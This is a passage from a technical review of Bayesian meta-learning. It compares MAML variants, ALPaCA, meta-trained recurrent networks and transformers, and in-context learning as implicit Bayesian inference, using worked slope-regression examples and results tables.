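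Smaller steps only partly avoid the problem. If kαλ is small, q is close to kα whatever the data are, as one would want from a prior, but the estimate then barely moves from its starting point. With α = 0.01, it takes 35 steps on the two points to reach an implied variance of 1, and the same 35 steps on the first point alone imply a variance of 0.42. That is better than 0.2, but the implied variance is still far from constant.

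Q can still act as a real prior if all tasks have the same support inputs and the inner loop always takes the same number of steps, because Q is then the same for every task. Even then, the outer loop learns the prior's mean in full but controls its covariance only through α and k. Two numbers can't describe a family in which some weights vary a lot from task to task and others hardly at all. Grant and colleagues point out that replacing α with a learned matrix would give more freedom. More loosely, early stopping on any linear problem pulls the estimate towards φ, most strongly in the directions about which the data contain least information, as long as the step size is small enough not to overshoot. Implicit MAML avoids the objection entirely because its inner loop has an explicit penalty that doesn't change with the data.

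In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights move and can depend on the labels as well as the inputs. Finn, Xu and Levine (*Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, 2018) state that the equivalence is then only locally approximate and that the exact form of the prior is intractable. They cite MAML's good results to suggest that this implicit prior may be better than a simple Gaussian, because it reflects the structure of the network. They may be right, but the results could have other causes. Grant and colleagues describe the adapted weights as the mode of an implicit posterior. This is hard to dispute but not very informative, since nearly any estimate is the mode of some posterior if the prior can be chosen afterwards.

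### What a point estimate leaves out

Suppose the inner loop returns only the exact posterior mean, 19/6. For a query at x = 3, the correct prediction has mean 9.5 and variance 2.5. A learner that treats 19/6 as the true slope predicts the same mean with variance 1, which accounts only for the noise. Its 95% intervals then contain the true y about 78% of the time. Its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) is 2.17, compared with 1.88 for the full posterior.

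The loss is worse when very different tasks fit the same examples. Suppose the slope in this family is instead always −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the only support point is at x = 0. That point gives no information about the slope. Under squared error the best point estimate is 0, a slope that no task in the family has. A Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and variance 4 would be wide enough, but its peak would still be at 0.

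Finn, Xu and Levine built an image version of this problem from CelebA, a dataset of faces labelled with attributes such as "wearing a hat" or "mouth slightly open". The support set contains five faces that share three attributes and five that don't. The real task is to detect a particular pair of those attributes, but all three possible pairs fit the support set. They sampled several classifiers for each support set and counted how many of the three pairs matched at least one classifier.

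| Method | Accuracy (%) | Pairs covered (of 3) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| MAML with noise added to the gradient | 84.3 | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| Probabilistic MAML, weaker penalty | 88.3 | 1.59 | 0.67 |
| Probabilistic MAML, stronger penalty | 87.8 | 1.94 | 0.56 |

MAML always produces one classifier, so its coverage is 1.00 by definition. The comparison with the noisy version is more useful. Noise alone gives nearly the same coverage as the paper's method but lowers accuracy by almost five points. Training the model to handle the noise recovers most of that accuracy and gives clearly better probabilities.

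### A Gaussian around the adapted weights

Grant and colleagues, who reinterpreted MAML as Bayesian inference, also proposed the first way to give it uncertainty. They used a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the point estimate. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the Hessian of the negative log posterior. In the slope example, the data contribute 5 to this Hessian and the prior contributes 1, so the variance is 1/6. The approximation is exact in this case. When used to estimate the log marginal likelihood, it includes a penalty of half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which counts against solutions that fit well only in a narrow region.

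LLAMA can't use the full Hessian of a network, so it uses the K-FAC approximation, which treats each layer separately and factors that layer's block of the Hessian into two much smaller matrices. On sine waves, after ten points from a new curve, the sampled networks all produced sinusoids, which varied more when the points covered only part of the range. On miniImageNet with five classes and one example of each, LLAMA scored 49.40% and MAML scored 48.70%. The confidence intervals are 1.8 points either side, so the difference could easily be chance. Training took nine hours, compared with five for MAML.

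This experiment tests the Bayesian reading less directly than it seems to. LLAMA replaces the prior implied by early stopping, which has no convenient form in a network, with a fixed Gaussian of precision 0.001 (variance 1,000) for every weight. The coefficient on the determinant term, chosen by cross-validation, was 10⁻⁶, far below the ½ in the derivation. Grant and colleagues also assumed that a point estimate was enough for predictions on new data, so the accuracy figure doesn't reflect any averaging over the posterior.

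### Noise in the starting point

PLATIPUS, by Finn, Xu and Levine, puts the uncertainty in the initial weights instead. The outer loop learns a mean and a variance for each weight. To adapt to a new task, PLATIPUS takes a gradient step on the support set from the mean, adds Gaussian noise with the learned variances, and then runs MAML's usual inner loop from the noisy weights. Repeating this gives a set of different adapted networks. During training, PLATIPUS draws the noisy weights from a second Gaussian, centred on a gradient step taken with the query set. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps this Gaussian close to the one available at test time, whose gradient step uses only the support set.

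The slope example shows a weakness in this design. An inner step with α = 1/6 on both points shrinks any difference in the starting slope to a sixth, so noise of variance 1 in the start becomes variance 1/36 in the adapted slope. The correct posterior variance is 1/6, six times as large. The missing 5/36 comes from the noise in the two observations, which a noisy start doesn't reproduce. The outer loop could compensate by learning a starting variance of 6, but with only the first point, the adapted slope would then have variance 4.2 instead of the correct 0.5, so no single starting variance suits both support sets. Finn and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, calling their estimate of the posterior variance "relatively impoverished", and suggest making it depend on the support set. Nguyen and colleagues make the related criticism that PLATIPUS still relies on MAML's point estimate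 for the task's own weights.

On miniImageNet, PLATIPUS reached 50.13%, again within the margin of error of MAML's 48.70%. Finn and colleagues didn't expect a large gain because the benchmark contains little ambiguity. In the same comparison, Meta-SGD, which has no Bayesian element, scored 50.71%. In a regression experiment, they selected each new data point for PLATIPUS where its sampled curves differed most. Its error fell much faster than MAML's, but MAML was given random points, so the comparison doesn't establish how good the uncertainty estimates are.

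### Interacting copies of the network

Kim and colleagues' Bayesian MAML represents the posterior by several complete sets of weights, called particles. Its inner loop uses Stein variational gradient descent, which moves each particle along an average of all the particles' gradients, weighted towards nearby particles. A second term pushes the particles apart so that they don't all converge on one solution. With a single particle, the method reduces to MAML. Because the particles need not form a bell shape, they can in principle represent several separate solutions, which a Laplace approximation can't do.

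"Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning" also changes the outer loop, because a training objective that rewards only query accuracy can overfit the training tasks even when the inner loop is Bayesian. With its "chaser" loss, training updates the particles for a few steps on the support set, then for a few more with the query set included. It then adjusts the initial particles to bring the earlier positions closer to the later ones. The target is therefore an approximate posterior given more data, whereas MAML minimizes query error.

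Kim and colleagues compared Bayesian MAML throughout with an ensemble of as many independent MAML models as it had particles, which is the fair comparison for such a method. Bayesian MAML had lower error on sine waves of varying frequency, most clearly with few training tasks, and was more accurate on miniImageNet. It also did better when the model could request labels for the images it was least certain about, which is some evidence that its uncertainty is informative. More particles didn't always help. Ten did slightly worse than five on miniImageNet, which Kim and colleagues attribute to instability in the Stein method. The particles in the miniImageNet experiments shared all layers except the last to save memory, so the posterior covered only the last layer.

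Kim and colleagues also concede that a few steps with a few particles won't reach the full posterior of a neural network. They argue that reaching it isn't desirable anyway, since much of that posterior is of no use for other tasks. This is a reasonable engineering position, but it means the particles are not strictly samples from the posterior.

### Gradient steps on a mean and a variance

Ravi and Beatson (2019), in *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning*, keep MAML's inner loop but change what it updates. Every weight has a mean and a variance, and the outer loop learns starting values for both. These starting values also define the prior. The inner loop takes gradient steps on

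expected loss on the support set + KL divergence from the prior

where the expectation is over weights drawn from the current Gaussian. For the slope example, this quantity has its minimum at mean 19/6 and variance 1/6, the exact posterior. With only the first point it moves to mean 3.5 and variance 1/2, also exact, and the same prior serves in both cases. The first step with α = 1/6 moves the mean just as MAML's does, because the KL term is flat at the prior. A second step then leaves the mean at 19/6, whereas MAML's second step went on to 3.36. The variance takes longer. A first step of the same size on the variance itself lowers it only from 1 to 0.58.

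So the objection to the early-stopping prior doesn't apply to this method, provided the inner loop runs long enough to get near the minimum. Two practical compromises weaken the guarantee. The Gaussian treats all weights as independent, which they aren't in a trained network, and Ravi and Beatson had to scale down the KL term to get good results on images.

The method was slightly less accurate than MAML. On miniImageNet with one example per class, it scored 45.0%, compared with 47.0% for the paper's own implementation of MAML and 47.8% for PLATIPUS. The order was similar on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs. The method was better calibrated than both others on every image task tested, meaning its stated confidence was closer to how often it was right. It was also less likely to be confident about images from classes that weren't in the task.

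Their other experiment shows how uncertainty can help an agent explore. In the wheel bandit, an agent sees a point in a disc and chooses one of five arms. One arm always gives a reward of about 1.2. Outside an inner circle of radius δ, one of the other four arms gives about 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. When δ is close to 1, the high-reward region is a thin ring, and an agent that doesn't explore will miss it. Ravi and Beatson's agent drew one network from its posterior at each step and took the best action under that network (Thompson sampling). The MAML agent took the action its point estimate rated best. The table shows the reward each method lost relative to perfect play, as a percentage of what random play lost.

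| Method | Steps | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Linear (no earlier tasks) | 80,000 | 0.95 | 4.65 | 49.63 |
| MAML | 80,000 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 9.81 |
| Ravi and Beatson | 80,000 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 4.66 |
| MAML | 2,000 | 1.79 | 6.08 | 55.53 |
| Ravi and Beatson | 2,000 | 1.36 | 3.51 | 35.04 |

The posterior makes almost no difference over the long run when little exploration is needed, but at δ = 0.99 it halves the loss. Most of the improvement over Neural Linear, though, comes from training on other wheels beforehand, which MAML also does. The MAML agent chose actions greedily and had no way to explore on purpose, so part of its deficit may come from the greedy rule and could shrink with even a crude exploration strategy.

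### An exact update of the last layer

ALPaCA, from Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, gives up gradient steps in the inner loop. A network turns each input x into a vector of features f(x), and the output is a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise. Only the coefficients of this last layer adapt to a task. They have a Gaussian prior, so their posterior is available in closed form:

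new precision = prior precision + sum of f(x)f(x)ᵀ

new mean = (new precision)⁻¹ × (prior precision × prior mean + sum of f(x)y)

variance of a prediction = noise variance × (1 + f(x)ᵀ (new precision)⁻¹ f(x))

With a single feature, f(x) = x, these formulas are the ones used in the slope example. Harrison and colleagues compute the same result one observation at a time, as a Bayesian filter does.

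The outer loop learns the features and the prior's mean and precision by maximising the probability of later points given a random number of earlier ones. The prior has to work for all the numbers of earlier points used in training, and the exact update ensures that the same prior is used each time. The precision is a full matrix, so the prior can represent families of tasks in which some coefficients vary more than others, or vary together.

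Harrison and colleagues compared ALPaCA with MAML on two synthetic families, the sine waves from the 2017 MAML experiments and a set of step functions. ALPaCA had a lower mean squared error at every number of data points, especially when there were few. It often needed only one point to estimate nearly the whole sine wave well. On simulated pendulums and hopping robots, MAML gained little from the first few observations, and extra gradient steps sometimes made it overfit. The pattern was less clear in recordings of people changing lanes in a driving simulator, where MAML improved quickly at first and ALPaCA improved more steadily. Harrison and colleagues suggest that these data are hard to describe with one Gaussian because drivers could either stay in lane or switch.

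ALPaCA's posterior is exact only for a linear model with Gaussian noise of known size, and ALPaCA treats the learned features as certain. Its variance therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a new task needs features the training tasks didn't. Raghu and colleagues found that MAML itself adapts little beyond the head on familiar image benchmarks, so freezing the features may do little harm on tasks close to the training ones. On unfamiliar tasks, it is likely to make predictions less accurate and more overconfident.

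### Are the uncertainty estimates trustworthy?

The usual measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Nguyen and colleagues compared four methods on miniImageNet with one example per class. One was their own, VAMPIRE, which also takes gradient steps on a mean and a variance for each weight.

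| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| MAML | 0.041 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.032 |
| Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning | 0.026 |
| VAMPIRE | 0.008 |

All three Bayesian methods improve on MAML, but MAML's error of 0.041 means its confidence was off by only about four percentage points, which left little room for improvement. Uncertainty matters most when a new task differs from the earlier ones or when the query lies far from the support set, and miniImageNet tests neither case.

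*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports much worse calibration when predicting the course of a patient's disease scores from a few earlier measurements. For predictions far from those measurements, its non-Bayesian meta-learner had an ECE of 0.64 and put nearly all its probability on a single score. The Bayesian version spread the probability more widely and lowered the ECE to 0.39. Its confidence was still wrong by 39 percentage points on average, which is too much for a doctor to rely on.

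The evidence on Bayesian MAML is similarly mixed. *MetaKoopman* (2026) tests models of a truck and two simulated robots under changed conditions, such as disabled joints, and measures the correlation between each model's predicted uncertainty and its actual squared error. Bayesian MAML scored between 0.56 and 0.62 on the three datasets, while the paper's own method, which makes structured Bayesian updates to a model of the dynamics, scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Bayesian MAML's predicted uncertainty is therefore a fair guide to where its errors will be large, though another baseline, EMLP, did slightly better on all three datasets. The correlation would be the same if every predicted variance were ten times too small, so the paper goes too far in treating a high correlation as a sign of good calibration.

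Michael Volpp's 2024 dissertation, *Bayesian Meta-Learning for Probabilistic Modeling and Optimization*, found that leading Bayesian meta-learning methods often approximate the posterior so poorly that their uncertainty estimates are not good enough for practical applications. Volpp worked mainly on neural processes, which summarise each task in a short vector and infer a distribution over that vector, so the finding doesn't automatically apply to MAML's variants. Still, a posterior over a short vector should be easier to approximate than one over all the weights of a network. Volpp improved the predictions significantly by replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of several, which can represent more than one explanation of the data.

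Uncertainty can also disappear during training. *Meta-Learning with Shared Amortized Variational Inference* examines VERSA, a method in which a network reads the support set and outputs a distribution over the classifier's weights. When training used only a few random samples per step, which is faster, the learned prior collapsed to a single point and the model became deterministic, even though its equations include a variance for every weight. A different training objective prevented the collapse and improved accuracy.

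The results look better when only a few parameters adapt. *Variational meta-learning inference for low dimensional neural system identification* (2026) fits models of dynamical systems by finding a MAP estimate for each new system and placing a Laplace approximation around it, much as Grant and colleagues proposed for whole networks. It checks how often the measured outputs fall inside intervals of a given nominal probability, which is a more demanding test than correlation. After adaptation on 100 time steps, the intervals were well calibrated, and they narrowed as the sequence grew longer. With few parameters, the Hessian is small enough to handle without the drastic simplifications that LLAMA needed.

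*Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) applies Ravi and Beatson's approach to language models with seven and eight billion weights, and evaluates accuracy and ECE on text-classification tasks held out from training. The models still adapt by gradient descent, taking five steps on each new dataset.

However, a Laplace approximation doesn't require gradient steps in the inner loop. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) adds one to trained recurrent agents without changing their weights or performance. It found that the agents' internal representations of the current task were overconfident. A network that adapts only through its activations can therefore have the same fault as MAML, even though its architecture doesn't limit it to a point estimate.

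## Networks with fixed weights that learn to act as Bayesian filters (from 2019)

In the slope example, one gradient step with α = 1/6 gives the posterior mean for one support set but not for others. A network that adapts through its activations isn't tied to a step size in this way. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that when such a network is trained on sequences from many tasks, with a loss on every prediction, it achieves the lowest possible loss if its predictions match a Bayesian filter's after any number of examples. The argument is hard to dispute, but it describes only the minimum of the loss, which trained networks sometimes don't reach.

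### Why the Bayesian prediction has the lowest loss

Each round of training draws a task and generates a sequence of observations from it. The network assigns a probability to each observation based on the earlier ones, and the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation that came next. The network's memory starts from the same state for each sequence, and nothing in the input identifies the task.

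Write P(task) for how often training draws each task. Since the loss depends only on the sequence, the relevant quantity is the probability of a sequence averaged over tasks:

P(sequence) = sum over tasks of P(task) × P(sequence | task)

If the network gives a sequence the probability π(sequence), its expected loss is

−sum over sequences of P(sequence) log π(sequence) = entropy of P + KL(P ‖ π)

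The entropy doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals P. The best network therefore gives each observation its conditional probability under P, which by Bayes' rule is

P(next | past) = sum over tasks of P(task | past) × P(next | task, past)

This is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions for the individual tasks, weighted by each task's posterior probability. The posterior appears in the solution even though the training procedure never computes it.

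In the slope example, the best prediction at x = 3 after the point (1, 5) has mean 10.5 and variance 5.5. Adding the point (2, 6) changes the mean to 9.5 and the variance to 2.5. The same weights have to produce both predictions, because the training loss includes both. If training uses squared error instead of log loss, the best outputs are the means alone.

On any one task, the solution's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor told the task in advance by at most −log P(task), however long the sequence. This bound is about 6.9 nats for a task that makes up a thousandth of the training distribution, and there is no bound for a task that training never includes.

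The argument holds only if the network has enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, training converges to weights that do so, and the test tasks come from the training distribution. It also does not cover sequences longer than those in training, since they never contributed to the loss.

### What the network has to remember

To predict this well, a recurrent network must keep a sufficient statistic in its state, a summary that allows the same predictions as the whole past. In the slope example, the sum of x² and the sum of xy are enough, and after the two points they are 5 and 17. The filter's mean and variance contain the same information.

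So the state must hold the same information as a Kalman filter's, but the designer doesn't set aside a place for a covariance, and the information may be spread over many activations. An observer can see the uncertainty only in the predictions. In a network trained with log loss, it appears as the width of the predictive distribution. Even a network that outputs a single number needs it to weight the next observation correctly. To test this, one can raise the y of a third observation at x = 1 by 1. The prediction at x = 3 should then go up by 3/7, three times the correct gain of 1/7.

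Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells to predict tosses of coins with unknown bias, in sequences of ten. The exact Bayesian predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, and after t tosses it gives heads a probability of (heads + 1)/(t + 2). Its possible states form a grid, in which heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads. The LSTM's states, plotted along their two main directions of variation, formed a very similar grid.

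A transformer doesn't need to keep a running summary of the examples, because it could recompute the posterior from them at each position. Calling it a Bayesian filter is therefore a claim only about its predictions, not about how it computes them.

### Recurrent networks against exact Bayesian agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on 14 families of tasks with known optimal solutions, ten of them prediction problems and four of them two-armed bandits. One of the prediction problems resembles the slope example with x = 1 every time. The network receives noisy measurements of a number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise also has variance 1, so the optimal gain falls from 1/2 at the first measurement to 1/21 at the twentieth.

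For each family they trained ten LSTM networks on episodes of 20 steps. The networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from optimal predictions, and on the bandits the networks earned essentially the same reward as optimal play. The runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. Networks without recurrence, which received only a short window of recent observations, did much worse. But these problems are small, and Duan and colleagues' recurrent network had performed worse than optimal play on much larger bandits.

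Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the LSTM and the optimal agent. They trained one small network to translate the LSTM's state into the optimal agent's state, such as the counts of heads and tails, and another to do the reverse. When the optimal agent continued from a translated LSTM state, its output closely matched the LSTM's own. Translating in the other direction was less reliable, probably because the LSTM stores more than it needs. For example, the sequences heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states.

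Being able to translate the states is, by itself, weak evidence that training produced something like Bayesian updating. A recurrent network with random weights also tends to reach a different state for every history, and a translator can work out the counts from that state. Mikulik and colleagues found that the states often matched about as well before training as after it. The agreement in outputs is therefore better evidence.

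### When the source changes without warning

In all these tasks the unknown quantity stays fixed for the whole episode. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) used sequences of 0s and 1s in which the probability of a 1 jumps to a new value at unmarked points. An optimal predictor must account for every possible placement of the jumps.

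Suppose, for example, that eight 0s are followed by three 1s, and that there was either no jump or a jump after the eighth 0, with equal prior probability. After n observations from a single segment, the exact predictor gives the next observation a probability of (number of 1s + ½)/(n + 1) of being 1. Without a jump, this is 3.5/12, or 0.29. With a jump, only the last three observations count, and it is 3.5/4, or 0.875. The three 1s are 165 times as probable if there was a jump, so the average of the two predictions, weighted by the updated probability of each history, is 0.87. The predictor has almost entirely discarded the first eight observations, whereas a filter for a fixed quantity would continue to use them.

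Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network and a transformer on sequences of 256 symbols, then compared the networks with two exact algorithms, each optimal for a different pattern of jumps. On one pattern, every network matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly, whatever its random initialisation. On the other, the best run of each architecture came close to optimal, except the simplest recurrent network, which did slightly worse. When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as an estimator that receives the jump times.

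They also proved that a model without memory, whose prediction at each step ignores the earlier observations, can't match the Bayesian one, however expressive it is otherwise.

The networks also learned the prior of their training data, which is a disadvantage when the test data have a different prior. Networks trained on one pattern of jumps did worse on another, much as the exact algorithm for the first pattern did. Performance also fell gradually on longer sequences, of up to 4,096 symbols, with the LSTMs declining least. A formula for updating a posterior would work equally well at any length, so the networks have learned an approximation that is accurate over the range of lengths they trained on.

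### Choosing the prior by sampling from it

If training on tasks from a prior teaches a network Bayesian prediction for that prior, the same training can be used to build a Bayesian predictor for a chosen prior. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) choose a prior, generate artificial datasets from it, and train a transformer, which they call a prior-data fitted network (PFN), to predict held-out points. Given a real dataset and a query as input, the trained network produces a prediction in a single forward pass. The method requires only a program that samples from the prior, which is often easy to write even when no formula for the posterior exists.

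The transformer receives no information about the order of the examples, so its prediction can't depend on that order. For regression, it outputs a bar chart of probabilities over ranges of y instead of a single Gaussian. In the earlier case where the slope is either −2 or 2 and the only support point is at x = 0, the correct prediction for x = 3 has one peak near −6 and another near 6, and the bar chart can represent both.

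The first test used Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth functions whose posterior can be computed exactly. The PFN's means and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones, and its predictions stayed close to optimal for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. When settings such as the smoothness were also unknown, there was no exact answer to compare with, but the PFN had a lower log loss than the two standard approximations. It was more than 200 times as fast as fitting the settings by optimisation, and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many samples from the posterior. These figures exclude training time, since the PFN is trained only once for each prior.

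Müller and colleagues also trained a PFN on a prior over neural networks of different designs. It outperformed all their baselines on a large benchmark of small tabular datasets, without being tuned for each one. TabPFN continued this work.

A PFN predicts each query separately and doesn't output a posterior over the parameters. In the two-slope example, it can give the correct two-peaked predictions at x = 3 and x = −3, but its output doesn't show that the two values must have opposite signs. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) extended the approach so that the network produces samples from the posterior. On real datasets, for models such as generalised linear regression, the samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC. A network can therefore output explicit uncertainty about the parameters without weight updates,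 but it has to be built and trained to do so.

### In-context learning as inference of a latent concept

With language models, nobody chooses the prior or lays out the training text as tasks. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that ordinary documents can serve as tasks. In their account, each document has a latent concept, roughly its type and format, that governs what tends to follow what. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. When a prompt lists names with their nationalities and ends with a name alone, the model infers the concept in the same way and supplies the missing nationality.

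The prediction is again an average over possible concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the correct concept makes each example three times as probable as a rival concept does, five examples favour it by 243 to 1. However, the joins between examples make a prompt unlike a natural document. A biography rarely goes straight from a nationality to another person's name, so each join is improbable under every concept and can distort the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that the information each example gives about the concept outweighs the distortion from the joins. Longer examples help because they provide more information per join.

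They tested this on artificial text generated from five concepts, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens in total. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The table gives the results for a vocabulary of 50 symbols and prompts of 64 examples.

| Model | Validation loss in pretraining | In-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2 |
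| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8 |

The theory assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, and the table suggests that the loss is a poor measure of how well a model fits it on prompts. The LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the larger transformers but was far more accurate. Prompts are rare under the pretraining distribution, so two models can have almost the same average loss and still make very different predictions on prompts.

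Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the order of the same four examples. Some of this variation may be consistent with exact inference, because the pretraining distribution doesn't treat the examples in a prompt as independent. Xie and colleagues didn't calculate how much of it is.

In-context learning failed when pretraining used only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts outside the original five. This account therefore explains how a model selects something it has already learned, but not how some transformers can learn a task that was absent from their training data.

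### How many training tasks are enough?

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, confirmed the Bayesian account in a harder case than a single family of tasks. They trained a transformer on linear functions of ten variables whose weights came from either of two Gaussians, one centred at 3 and the other at −3 in the first coordinate. The weights implied by the transformer's predictions were almost identical to the posterior mean for the mixture at every prompt length. The exact posterior identifies the Gaussian and solves the regression together, rather than one after the other, and the network's predictions followed it. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) finds that a transformer approximates the Bayesian prediction less well as the numbers of dimensions and mixture components grow.

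The training distribution in these experiments contained infinitely many tasks, but a real training set contains a finite number. By the log loss argument, a network that minimises its training loss perfectly on a finite set of tasks can never learn a slope outside that set. Suppose a network trains on only three tasks, with slopes 1, 2 and 3. For the points (1, 5) and (2, 6), the Bayesian estimate under a prior containing only these slopes is 2.99, compared with 3.17 under the Gaussian prior. With more data from a task whose true slope is 3.4, the estimate would settle at 3.

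*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers behave this way. Each task was a linear function of eight variables, with up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a Gaussian, trained the network on those alone, and compared it with two exact estimators. One uses the training tasks as its prior, and the other uses the full Gaussian, which makes it ridge regression.

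With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the finite-prior estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the Gaussian-prior estimator. Training on more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to the finite-prior estimator when there were up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but closer to the Gaussian-prior estimator when there were at least 2¹⁵ (32,768), even though the finite-prior estimator would have given a lower training loss.

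"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. The network's predictions are still close to Bayesian predictions under a wider prior that it was not trained on. The network can solve new tasks because the convergence condition fails.

The transformer did better on new tasks than an estimator that blurred each training task into a small Gaussian of the best possible width. Raventós and colleagues used this estimator to test whether the transformer's results could be explained by limited precision, which might leave it unable to tell thousands of stored tasks apart. The threshold number of training tasks rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ when the number of variables went from 8 to 32, whereas the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold. Making a small network wider or deeper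 raised it, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks.

### Why networks generalise first and memorise later

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the two estimators the memorising and the generalising predictor. They found the same two predictors in linear regression, classification, and predicting balls drawn from an urn. More training tasks moved the networks towards the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training moved them back towards the memorising one. Panwar and colleagues had also seen transformers generalise to a large set of tasks early in training and later lose this ability.

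The proposed explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has the lower training loss but has to store every task, while the generalising predictor needs only the distribution the tasks are drawn from. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as Bayesian inference over the two predictors, with a prior that favours the simpler one. This prior dominates early on, but evidence from the loss accumulates and can eventually outweigh it. With more tasks, memorising takes more storage and lowers the loss by less, so the switch to memorising comes later. They found that this delay grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

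Their model has three free parameters and doesn't use the network's weights, yet it predicts the network's outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they hadn't used to fit it. It takes the two candidate predictors as given, so it explains the choice between them better than it explains where they come from.

The threshold might therefore only mark the point where memorisation takes longer than anyone trained. Raventós and colleagues checked this with a smaller network. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the number of training steps before the network began to drift away from the Gaussian prior grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. With more tasks, the drift had not begun after two million steps, although the trend predicted that it would start far earlier. This is good evidence for a real change in how training proceeds, but no finite run can rule out a drift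 that begins very late.

### Supplying the prior in the context

A network's prior is normally fixed in its weights. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) point out in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that this is also true of PFNs and TabPFN, so changing the prior means retraining. The paper's transformer instead receives several complete datasets from related tasks before the examples from the new one. It can estimate the prior from those datasets, which is empirical Bayes in the forward pass. In the slope example, if the earlier datasets suggested slopes around 5 with variance 1, the estimate from the two points should change from 19/6 to (5 + 17)/6, about 3.67.

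They trained it on linear and logistic regression with eight variables, giving it 20 earlier datasets of 50 points each. The mean of the prior varied between −8 and 8 from one episode to the next. Within that range, the network closely matched MCMC that had the correct model and the same data. When the mean was outside it, the network did better than MCMC on new tasks with few examples, because the MCMC assumed that the mean lay inside the range. The researchers also checked that the network wasn't simply pooling all the data as if they came from one task, and found that its predictions were much closer to the correct Bayesian model's than to a pooled model's.

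A second test varied how often the prior produces extreme values. A network trained only on a prior with light tails handled moderately heavy ones, but failed when the tails were so heavy that the prior's variance or mean no longer existed. MCMC restricted to the same training range failed in almost the same places, so the network's errors can resemble those of a Bayesian with too narrow a prior. Including heavier tails in training removed most of the problem.

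The results were less favorable on real data, where the task was to predict air temperature from place, time and elevation. The extra datasets came from the same region at other times. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better).

| Training data | Test data | No extra datasets | Two extra datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2019 | Other points from 2019 | −2.02 | −2.33 |
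| All of 2019 | 2020 | −2.00 | −2.31 |
| First half of 2019 | Second half of 2019 | −0.39 | 7.13 |

The extra datasets helped when training had covered every season. When it hadn't, they made the predictions far worse, raising the mean squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. This problem didn't show up in validation data from the last two weeks of the training period, where the extra datasets had improved the score. The predictions of a version that treats the extra datasets as an unordered set worsened much less, from −0.58 to −0.20.

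Log-loss training does not train a network to become more cautious outside its training conditions. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes the same point about agents with memory, which after ordinary meta-training act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. The paper proposes changes to the training procedure, and in simple decision-making experiments the resulting agents responded differently when they lacked knowledge of the situation.

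## Small transformers trained on regression, and which algorithm they run (from 2022)

Mikulik and colleagues' recurrent networks and Müller and colleagues' transformers make nearly Bayesian predictions, but many calculations could produce those predictions. Linear regression is convenient for finding out which calculation a network uses, because several textbook algorithms solve it and their answers differ measurably when they stop early, when the data are noisy or when the inputs are unusually large.

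Much of the later work copies an experiment by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Each task is a linear function of 20 variables. The function's weights and the inputs come from a standard Gaussian, and the outputs have no added noise. The researchers trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters to predict each output from the examples before it.

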